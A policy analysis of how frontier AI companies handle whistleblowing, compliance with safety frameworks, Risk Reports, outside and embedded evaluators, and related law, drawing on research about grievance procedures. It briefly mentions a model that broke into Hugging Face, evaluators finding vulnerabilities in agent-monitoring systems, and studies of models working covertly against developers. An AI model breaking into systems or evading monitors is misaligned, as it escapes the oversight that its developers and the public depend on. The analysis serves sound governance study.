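| What the handler asks | Did the company comply with the RSP? | Did the right people decide with enough information? |
| Formal investigation of a framework breach | Yes | Only if the company treats it as misconduct |
| What the board learns | All reports each quarter, serious breaches promptly | Concerns that Compliance escalates |
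| Reports about the person in charge | At least one recipient is a director | No separate route described |
| Updates promised to the reporter | None in the RSP itself | Notice when the review ends |

OpenAI promises more to people who report misconduct. It aims to acknowledge reports within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. In cases such as retaliation or harassment, it may check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes. Its policy sets no deadlines for safety reviews.

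AIWI gave OpenAI detailed criticism of its three-page 2024 policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that the 13-page replacement significantly or partly addresses eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations, and calls it the most comprehensive policy from any frontier AI company. The most useful change may be that the Compliance team now coordinates reports. AIWI had objected to the heavy involvement of the legal department, whose duty is to protect the company. AIWI still finds no way to appeal under the new policy, and little evidence that Compliance is independent of executives.

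Other developers have published less. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) records that xAI said it had a policy but kept it private, and that the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. AIWI found in January 2026 that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their whistleblowing policies. These companies may have good procedures, but job applicants cannot check them before joining.

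### How a finding of "no breach" makes a rule

Suppose the investigator tells Anthropic's engineer that the gap in monitoring was not "noteworthy" because the cluster ran only small models. This may be right, but it also sets a precedent for what counts as "noteworthy". Staff who remember the case are unlikely to report the next gap on a similar cluster. After a few such findings, Anthropic would have a working rule about how long small models can run unmonitored, and that rule would not appear in the RSP or its changelog.

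Outsiders could criticise OpenAI's reading of its autonomy rule because the company explained it in a system card. If OpenAI had adopted the same reading in reply to an employee's report, the public would probably never have seen it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises to publish its findings on such reports. Anthropic's board could notice an interpretation developing across cases, but only if the quarterly updates include the reasons for rejecting reports.

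Research on workplace discrimination suggests that the people who handle such reports may treat them as ordinary management problems. For *Internal Dispute Resolution* (1993), Lauren Edelman, Howard Erlanger and John Lande interviewed people who handled discrimination complaints inside large organisations. The handlers tended to understand civil rights law as a general standard of fairness that good managers would follow anyway. They wanted to restore working relationships, and they often recast a claim of discrimination as a case of poor supervision or a clash of personalities. An employee might get a practical solution without anyone deciding whether the employer had violated her rights.

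OpenAI's written safety review procedure allows something similar, since a claim that the company broke its framework can end up classified as a "business or policy decision". The study does not show that OpenAI's reviewers reach this conclusion too often. It relied on interviews with handlers, so it is better evidence of how they thought about complaints than of how many they decided wrongly. Such classifications are also sometimes correct, because some complaints are about poor management and some safety reports are disagreements about policy.

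The comparison is inexact. Civil rights law came from outside the employer, and an employee could ask a court to apply it. Anthropic wrote the RSP itself, and no outside body is responsible for correcting the company's interpretation. This makes the problem worse, because that interpretation may be the only one that ever applies. On the other hand, experts who investigate a safety report may understand the technical issue better than a personnel manager understands discrimination law, though they are more likely to have worked on the model.

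Practical solutions also work less well for safety reports. Moving an employee away from a hostile supervisor may solve much of her problem even if nobody rules on her rights, but moving the engineer who reported the unmonitored cluster would leave it unmonitored. An investigator should therefore state in writing whether the company complied with the framework and whether it has removed the danger. The finding on compliance should quote the relevant wording so that a later reader can tell whether the investigator applied the rule or avoided it.

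### Speaking outside the company

An employee who disagrees with a finding may want to take the matter elsewhere. In 2024, some OpenAI employees learned that this could cost them a lot of money. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Koch also leads AIWI.

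In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. The letter asked companies to accept four principles, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for 'right to warn'* lists:

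- no agreements against disparagement, and no retaliation, over criticism about risks;
- a verifiable anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and independent organisations;
- a culture of open criticism, including in public, as long as it protects trade secrets;
- no retaliation against employees who share confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

The following month, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. According to a *Washington Post* report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, their letter alleged that OpenAI's agreements could penalise workers for raising concerns with federal regulators and required them to give up their right to whistleblower compensation.

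OpenAI published its first reporting policy that October. Its current policy allows staff to report to an outside authority at any time without telling the company, and points them to the California Attorney General's hotline. Anthropic's RSP now rules out non-disparagement obligations that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. If Anthropic offers an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, the signatory must remain free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause exists, which allows outsiders to learn about it and object.

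The fourth principle remains the hardest for companies to accept. In its statement on the revised policy, OpenAI (2026) cites the technology's importance to national security and says that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects. An employee might reasonably disagree with this restriction if executives had ignored a serious danger, but a company cannot easily let each person decide when to release its secrets.

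Staff in the European Union have a legal right close to what the letter asked for. According to OpenAI's EU appendix, the law may protect employees who disclose a problem publicly if they had reported it and nobody took appropriate action in time. It may also protect someone who reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger.

Reporting inside the company first has its own risks. AIWI cites SEC figures showing that 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, as had 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. These figures describe different groups, so they can't establish how much more often internal reporters suffer retaliation. An employer also can't punish someone for a report it never hears about. The figures show that reporting internally exposes people to retaliation, but they are weaker evidence that internal channels are badly run. AIWI advises employees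 to consult an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern.

### California's protections

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives some of these protections legal force. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that SB 53 protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their information reveals a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. They may report it to the Attorney General, federal authorities, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Employers must notify staff of these rights every year, and employees must acknowledge the notice.

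The Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty* that the Dodd-Frank Act, a federal financial law, does not protect employees from retaliation if they report only inside the company. SB 53, however, can protect an AI employee who tells only her manager.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must update the reporter every month and report to officers and directors every quarter, with a separate path for allegations against senior leaders. AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy does not explicitly include these monthly or quarterly updates, though the company may provide them in practice. Anthropic's quarterly updates to its board match the quarterly requirement, and the company could easily add monthly updates for reporters to its voluntary policy.

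Coverage under SB 53 depends on the company and on the employee's job. The law covers frontier developers, which are those that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must provide an anonymous channel. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) found in January that OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both thresholds. But Anthropic has published a framework for complying with SB 53, so it appears to accept that the law covers it.

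The special protections apply to employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher qualifies, but an engineer who maintains computing clusters may not. OpenAI does not restrict its anonymous channel to these employees, which is sensible because a company can't predict who will discover a problem.

Legal protection may also depend on which document the company breached, since a breach of the RSP alone does not necessarily violate SB 53. The engineer would have a stronger claim to protection if the missing monitoring also breached the compliance framework or created a catastrophic risk. AIWI reported that Anthropic's December policy described reports of RSP noncompliance as legally protected, but AIWI could not tell which law the company meant. Until that is clear, an employee would be wise to name every document and legal duty that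 may apply.

Even clear protections can be difficult to use, because an employer can usually give another reason for dismissing someone. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and cited sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies discriminating against him, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

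Under SB 53, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps her only if the law covers the subject of her report, and many product concerns fall short of a catastrophic risk. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law for its secure channel and notices to staff, though her title criticizes the protections overall.

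### Proposals in Congress

Congress had not passed equivalent federal protections by early November 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, but the bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

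The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It would protect reports of security vulnerabilities, violations of federal AI law, and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger. It does not list breaches of a voluntary framework, so an employee reporting one would still have to connect it to a danger or a federal law. Our engineer could argue that unmonitored agents were a specific danger, but someone who found a missing signature on a safety report would find that connection harder to make.

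Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have a broader draft in the House. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that it would combine whistleblower protections with safety audits and incident reporting, and would override state laws on model development for three years. Employees would gain federal protection, but might lose some of their state protection if courts decided that SB 53's whistleblower rules were laws on model development.

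### How many reports companies receive

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many reports it has received about its framework or how many it has upheld. The nearest thing to a figure is in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). When METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the risk report or the documents behind it, Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of RSP noncompliance related to sabotage risks or mitigations. This answer covers only sabotage, and METR did not state that it had checked the records.

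AIWI wants companies to publish the number of reports, the share made anonymously, the rate of retaliation and how satisfied reporters are with the process. The total number of reports could mislead, since a company that encourages reporting may look worse than one where people are afraid to speak. It would be more useful alongside the number of reports upheld and short, anonymised descriptions of what the company changed.

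### When a reporting channel has stopped working

If a reporting channel receives no reports, the company may be keeping its commitments, or its employees may not trust the channel. METR's review is a good reason not to assume that the commitments are being kept. Anthropic initially told METR that training had put negligible pressure on how the model expressed its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The error may not have breached the RSP, but it shows that outside questions can uncover a problem that no employee has reported. A compliance team that receives no reports can ask similar questions itself and survey staff on whether they know how to report.

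Employees who report a broken commitment and get no reasons for the outcome are likely to stop reporting. OpenAI promises to tell people when a safety review has ended and warns that not everyone will be satisfied. The warning is honest, but an employee who hears only that the review is over can't tell whether anyone understood her point. Confidentiality may prevent a full explanation, especially if another employee faces discipline, but the investigator can still tell her which rule they applied, how they interpreted it, and what evidence would change the conclusion.

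Findings should sometimes change a rule, but it matters whether the change tightens or loosens it. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late. It responded by clarifying the deadline and extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six, so that staff would not have to rush. The longer interval may have improved the tests, but it also loosened the commitment that Anthropic had missed. A compliance team can review closed cases once a year and check whether each upheld report led to a clearer rule, a stronger safeguard or no change. If an engineer later has to report another unmonitored cluster, the first investigation closed the gap without fixing its cause.

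## Checking whether the procedures were followed

An employee can report only what she happens to see, so checking whether a company keeps its commitments in general requires a deliberate search for evidence. An investigator can ask whether staff followed the procedure, whether their judgment was sound, and whether the risk fell. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 shows how staff can follow a procedure but still judge poorly and fail to reduce the risk.

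As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic drafted, criticised and approved the report as its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) requires. It even gave a copy of the internal criticism to METR, which reviewed the section on automated research.

The judgment that the risk was very low was weaker, because it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its tests. The key question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that the most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 45% and at 0.1% would have given the same answer. Five participants first gave less reassuring answers. After following up with them, Anthropic wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never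 directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these follow-up conversations, but it had only summaries of them.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. For example, the model had been in public use for months, and nobody had credibly reported it automating a field of research. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its report had not established it.

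The procedure also failed to reveal that a safeguard was partly missing. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse. If the gap was in the stronger protections that Anthropic activated in May 2025, it cannot have closed before April 2026, so it was open when Anthropic assessed the risk in February. That assessment was properly approved and stood for months despite overlooking the gap. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk, though to no more than "low". The RSP deserves some credit for the disclosure, because it requires each Risk Report to cover noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the last one.

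### What Anthropic found when it checked itself

Internal reviewers have the best access but are the least independent. Anthropic commits to regularly reviewing how it implements the RSP, and in October 2024, a year after the first version, it published four ways it had fallen short.

| What the policy called for | What Anthropic did | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations every three months | Finished the latest round three days late | Clarified the interval and extended it to six months |
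| Specified placeholder tasks for testing autonomy | Used other tasks without first amending the policy | Removed the ambiguity about whether it had to amend |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | Left basic techniques out of some tests, such as taking the best of several attempts | Began tracking such gaps systematically |
| Tests that establish a sixfold safety buffer | Relied on observation and rough predictions in one domain | Noted in the new policy that it could not yet predict buffers confidently |

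Outsiders can measure only the first lapse, which was about 3% of the interval. Anthropic gave no figures for the others and didn't name the domain. It concluded that all four lapses posed minimal risk, which may be true, but it was assessing its own failures to meet the requirements.

The disclosure was still valuable, since nobody outside could have discovered that evaluators had skipped a technique. But Anthropic published it on the day it replaced the policy, and drew two lessons: that the policy needed more flexibility and that Anthropic needed to track compliance better. Only the third lapse led to a stated change in how evaluators worked, and for the rest Anthropic changed the wording. Its page of policy updates contains no comparable list between then and May 2026.

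Anthropic has also published internal criticism of a safety argument. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. Anthropic released the report with a review by two other employees and one by METR, so readers could compare the internal and external objections. Publishing such reviews takes little effort and lets outsiders see disagreement inside a company, and other developers could do the same.

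### The yearly review of procedure

Anthropic commits to commissioning a third party to assess, about once a year, whether it followed the RSP's main procedural commitments. The review is meant to focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic does not promise to publish the result, and does not appear to have published one so far. The RSP has detailed rules on who may review Risk Reports, but none on who may carry out this review.

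Outsiders can do a little of this checking. A Risk Report must describe the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic published its August report on the 14th, and *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) gives the coverage date as 15 July, exactly at the limit. thezvi also remarks that a month now seems like quite a while, which is a fair criticism of the rule, though Anthropic complied with it. A reviewer would need internal records to establish that at least 200 employees received the unredacted report, that the board got its quarterly updates on noncompliance, and that the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approved each release before it happened.

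An ordinary audit firm could do such a narrow review, because comparing two dates takes no expertise in AI. The company would also find it hard to dispute the result. The reviewer would have caught the three-day delay in 2024, but would probably have passed the February Risk Report, since a poorly designed survey is not a procedural breach.

### Outside review of Risk Reports

External reviewers assess the quality of the reasoning in a Risk Report. Anthropic must commission a review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research, which GovAI calls a very high bar. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right. The chief executive, the RSO, the board and the Long-Term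 Benefit Trust (LTBT) can each make that finding, so management alone cannot prevent it.

Since April 2026, the LTBT has also been able to request a review of any Risk Report. According to thezvi, it did not request one for the August report. METR's reviews so far have therefore been voluntary on Anthropic's part.

That may soon change, but the wording is unclear. The duty to commission a review depends on a model crossing the research threshold, whereas Anthropic declared in November that the company as a whole had met it. Anthropic could argue that no single model has, but on that reading the acceleration route might never trigger a review. The RSP states that the threshold is meant to reflect the definition of a highly capable model, so the better reading is that the first condition is now met. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027, and the LTBT could settle the matter by requesting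 a review.

Anthropic selects the reviewers, but it must consult the board and get the LTBT's approval. Reviewers must understand how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individuals doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals may not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Reviewers receive the report with only the redactions needed to comply with the law or protect Anthropic's legal rights. The company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on the evidence, the reasoning and whether the redactions are justified. They must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including concerns about Anthropic's conduct.

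METR had less freedom when it reviewed the February report, because Anthropic could veto publication, an arrangement METR wants to end. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, and METR published its finding that the evidence was inadequate. METR also expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey. For a separate report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed the original of 11 February and a revised version it received on 3 March. These reviews can evidently change what a company publishes, though correcting the account of a survey does not make a model safer.

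METR's reviews are also slow. METR received the supporting material for the February report on 6 March and finished its review 52 days later, on 27 April. It published its review of the August report's section on misalignment on 20 October, 67 days after the report came out, and its review of the section on automated research on 5 November, after 83 days. The 30-day target did not apply to these voluntary reviews, but a release decision can't wait that long for advice. By then, METR had published an evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

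Reviewers who cover several companies need each one's cooperation. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any participant could withdraw at any time and for any reason, and could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR drew attention to a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. These terms may have been needed to get rivals into one report, but readers therefore can't assume they have been told about every omission.

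### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside the company can test a safeguard for weaknesses, whereas a reviewer of procedures would only record that it exists. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR gave Anthropic a 26-page report and showed a redacted version to some of its own staff (METR, 2026). In October METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and had also found new weaknesses.

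In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to make such access routine. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication because they feared that trade secrets would reach rivals. One idea was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

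Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October (Reuters, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November (thezvi).

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff with access like that of the risk assessment teams; no company veto, but narrow redactions |
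| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could work covertly against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
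| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality and coverage of tests for alignment | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some published findings |

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of these. METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, but it can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Readers of its assessment of research acceleration, for instance, at least know that important evidence is missing. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

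Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the parallel is imperfect. Banks do not choose their examiners, but Anthropic chose METR, and it chose Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is big enough not to depend on Anthropic, but the joint group gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

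thezvi's main objection to OpenAI's agreements is that none of the four organisations will check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, giving the attack on Hugging Face as an example, and got a narrower assignment. The evaluators also have no access to OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired, and who had worked closely with METR on its Hugging Face report, argue that this makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide.

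The objection is right about the scope, though the work may still be useful. Apollo needs monitoring records to examine whether OpenAI's models have attempted subversion during internal use, so it might well notice if OpenAI had left monitoring off for some models. But it would find that broken commitment only by accident, and the limits on publishing what employees say would still apply.

### Scoring what companies publish

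Outsiders without access can still score public documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) assesses twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores, so companies can dispute individual scores.

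Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. It is fairer to compare each company with what others already promise. A framework that combined the twelve companies' best commitment on each criterion would score 54%. On governance alone, it would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Companies can't easily claim that a governance rule is impractical when a competitor has already adopted it.

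In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and used them to score 16 companies that had signed in 2023 or 2024. A company earned a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%.

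The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven scores of zero. Wang and colleagues gave the same score to a company that did nothing and one that published nothing, so a zero does not mean that a company broke its promise. Companies also have good reasons to be discreet about security, and some signatories mostly don't develop models. The 17% average is therefore much better evidence that companies published little than that their security was weak. It still supports the study's recommendation that companies should have to disclose how they meet such commitments.

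Both exercises score documents, so neither can detect a rule that nobody follows. OpenAI's framework would have received the same score from Stelling and colleagues whether or not the company was monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. The scores would not have revealed Anthropic's classifier gap either. A score can also be too low if a company has a careful practice that it never wrote up. Because writing a paragraph is easier than changing how engineers work, a company under pressure to improve its score may change only its documents. Document scores are more useful for tracking promises over time, since a scorer can compare successive versions and see where a commitment has become weaker.

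### A checklist for telling a working procedure from a paper one

Someone with access to internal records can look for four things that a company can't produce just by writing a better policy.

- Dated decisions. Staff should have set the pass mark before the test and given their recommendation before the release. File histories are better evidence than the date typed at the top of a document, which anyone can fill in afterwards.
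- Recorded dissent. The file should contain at least some written objections, with the name of the person who answered each one and the reason. If it contains none, the assessor can ask the reviewers privately what they disagreed about.
- Changed outcomes. The company should be able to name a launch it delayed, a safeguard it replaced or a claim it withdrew because of a review. The assessor should confirm with the reviewers that they had asked for the change.
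- Closed corrective actions. Each lapse needs an owner, a deadline and a later test of the repair. For the classifier gap, the record should establish when Anthropic closed it, whether anyone searched eleven months of traffic for misuse, and what would alert staff to a similar gap today.

The assessor should choose which cases to examine, because the company would offer its best ones. It also helps to start from the computer logs, since the approval files cover only the decisions that somebody documented. The assessor can list every model that ran in a given week and ask for the file on each, which will also reveal any models that nobody reviewed.

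## Evidence from other regulated fields on when internal procedures work

An assessor with access to the records can find out whether one company followed its procedures. Learning which kinds of procedure tend to change what companies do requires studying many companies over many years, and the oldest AI safety framework dates from 2023. American employers, by contrast, have been writing procedures against discrimination since the 1960s, and sociologists have studied these employers for much of that time. Other researchers have studied privacy officers, polluting factories and ethics staff in technology companies. The results range from discouraging to fairly hopeful, and most of the difference seems to depend on who checked the procedures and what power the staff had.

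### How employers came to define compliance

Lauren Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity describes a loop in which employers help to decide what the law requires of them.

1. Congress passes a law in general words. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but does not list the procedures an employer needs in order to comply.
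2. Employers build something visible in response, such as an equal opportunity office or a grievance procedure, through which an employee can appeal against a manager's decision.
3. Personnel managers, consultants and lawyers carry these structures from firm to firm, often with a warning about what may happen to an employer without them.
4. Managers begin to understand the law through the structures. Whether someone broke the law can then drop out of sight, as it did for many of the complaint handlers Edelman and her colleagues interviewed for their 1993 study.
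5. Courts accept the structures as evidence that the employer complied. Other employers now have a legal reason to copy them.

*The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, Dobbin's review of Edelman's book *Working Law*, describes a loop in which firms become more like legal systems, with their own rules and hearings, while judges and regulators adopt the firms' ideas about good management.

This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. A personnel manager may sincerely believe in the grievance procedure she recommends, and a judge who sees a fair-looking procedure has some reason to think better of the employer. The loop becomes a problem if many of these procedures don't prevent discrimination and courts accept them without checking whether they do.

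### Grievance procedures that no law required

Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, asked why American employers had begun to give non-union staff a formal right of appeal when no law required it. She chose 52 organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area from telephone directories and interviewed their personnel directors to find out when each procedure began. She counted a procedure only if it was in writing and allowed review at two or more higher levels, so a promise that the manager's door was always open did not qualify.

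| Period | Organisations creating their first procedure | All procedures created |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Civil Rights Act of 1964 | 9 | 10 |
| 1964 to 1975 | 7 | 8 |
| 1975 to 1983 | 16 | 25 |
| Date unknown | 2 | 2 |

The first row covers more than a century. The rate rose noticeably between 1965 and 1968, soon after the Act, and then kept climbing. A model with an exponentially growing rate fitted the years after 1964 much better than one with a constant rate, as one would expect if employers were copying each other.

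Organisations close to the government created procedures first. Private firms with substantial federal contracts were 3.2 times as likely to create a procedure as other private firms. Federal officials audited these contractors, and the government could give their contracts to other firms. Closeness to government had most of its effect in the decade after the Act, when political support for civil rights was strongest. The share of staff in unions made no significant difference. This is evidence against the common explanation that employers mainly wanted to keep unions out, although some of Edelman's interviewees mentioned that motive.

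Personnel professionals seem to have done much to spread grievance procedures. They took their methods with them when they changed jobs and promoted them in their professional journals. A 1982 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, which Edelman quotes, assured managers that the out-of-pocket costs of due process were "peanuts" and that evidence of a fair internal hearing could help them in court. Between 1975 and 1983, organisations that had created new personnel offices created grievance procedures at a higher rate than other organisations.

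The study's sample was small and not random, and Edelman acknowledges that it would be very hard to separate a wish to look legitimate from a wish for efficiency or control. The people she interviewed could give reasons for only 22 of the 45 procedures, citing the law for 11 and fairness for 10. The timing and the contractors' behaviour are better evidence than these recollections. Together they are good evidence that legal pressure can spread procedures the law does not require, but they don't establish that the procedures helped anyone. Several personnel directors volunteered that employees rarely used them.

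Employers believed that a grievance procedure would protect them in court before judges had begun to give such procedures weight. Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger (1999), in *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation*, call this kind of belief a "rational myth", a widely shared story about which solution is sensible that people accept before there is much evidence for it. Personnel professionals promoted grievance procedures as a defence against lawsuits, and employers adopted them partly for that reason. Judges then began to treat the procedures as a sign of fair treatment, so the professionals' advice became more accurate because so many employers had followed it.

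The Supreme Court's decisions on sexual harassment followed a similar path. In 1986 it held that having a grievance procedure did not automatically protect an employer. In two decisions in 1998 it allowed employers a defence to some harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures available. Dobbin complains that judges applying this test may now look for a grievance procedure and "check the box". The test itself requires more, since a procedure that nobody dares to use is not reasonable care.

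### What judges did with the procedures

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the last step of the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. The study recorded whether the judge mentioned an employer's structures, treated them as relevant to whether discrimination had occurred, or deferred to them. A judge deferred by inferring from a structure that the employer had not discriminated, without examining whether the structure was adequate.

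Suppose a woman claims that her employer refused to promote her because of her sex, and the employer produces her annual performance ratings. The judge can examine the rating system by asking whether managers gave men the same ratings for the same work, or defer to it by reasoning that a company with a formal rating system probably promotes people on merit.

Deference increased over the period. It was most likely when plaintiffs lacked clout and when judges had to rule on something they could not observe, such as an employer's intentions. Judges deferred more often in cases about intentional unequal treatment than in hostile work environment cases, even though the Supreme Court's 1998 decisions had expressly made grievance procedures relevant to the latter. The sample ends only a year after those decisions, so it mostly reflects how judges were already ruling.

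In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) analysed the same opinions and found that employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred. The effect was larger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees more, so sympathy with the law's purpose did not protect judges from the mistake. Krieger and colleagues suggest that a familiar procedure makes a judge think of a rational and fair employer, and that the judge keeps this quick impression unless something prompts a closer look.

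The win rates may have causes other than judicial deference. A judge who has already decided for the employer may mention its procedures to support the result, and employers with elaborate procedures may discriminate less. The statistics cannot fully exclude either possibility, but neither would excuse a judge who treated a procedure as proof without asking whether it worked. The harder problem is that judges may sometimes have examined a procedure without writing about it, so the study may count some careful judges as careless.

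Deference also affects disputes that never reach a judgment. According to Dobbin, Edelman's data show that employees' lawyers advise clients to drop their cases when the employer points to its diversity programmes, including sham ones. The lawyers expect that a judge would defer to those programmes.

### Whether the procedures changed anything

Researchers cannot easily count incidents of harassment, because better procedures may lead more people to report it. Dobbin and Kalev (2019) used the number of women managers as their measure instead in *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*. Women often leave their jobs after being harassed, so a programme that reduces harassment should help a company keep its current and future women managers.

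A study of 805 companies over 32 years found that the number of women managers fell after companies introduced grievance procedures or harassment training for ordinary employees. The number rose after companies introduced training that encouraged managers to look for signs of trouble and intervene. The effects varied between groups of women and depended on how many women were already in management.

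Dobbin and Kalev use retaliation to explain the surprising finding that grievance procedures can do harm. A procedure invites women to come forward, but it often fails to satisfy those who do and exposes them to punishment. Dobbin reports in his review that nearly half of the people who complain of discrimination allege that their employer retaliated. Although these allegations are not findings of retaliation, they help explain why someone might leave after complaining.

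The number of women managers is only an indirect measure of how safe women are at a company. Companies may also adopt a grievance procedure when trouble is already growing, and then lose women because of the trouble rather than the procedure. Comparing the same companies over many years reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The training results make it less likely that troubled companies explain the whole pattern, because those companies would have reason to train their managers too. Even with these doubts, the adoption of a grievance procedure is not evidence that women at a company have become safer.

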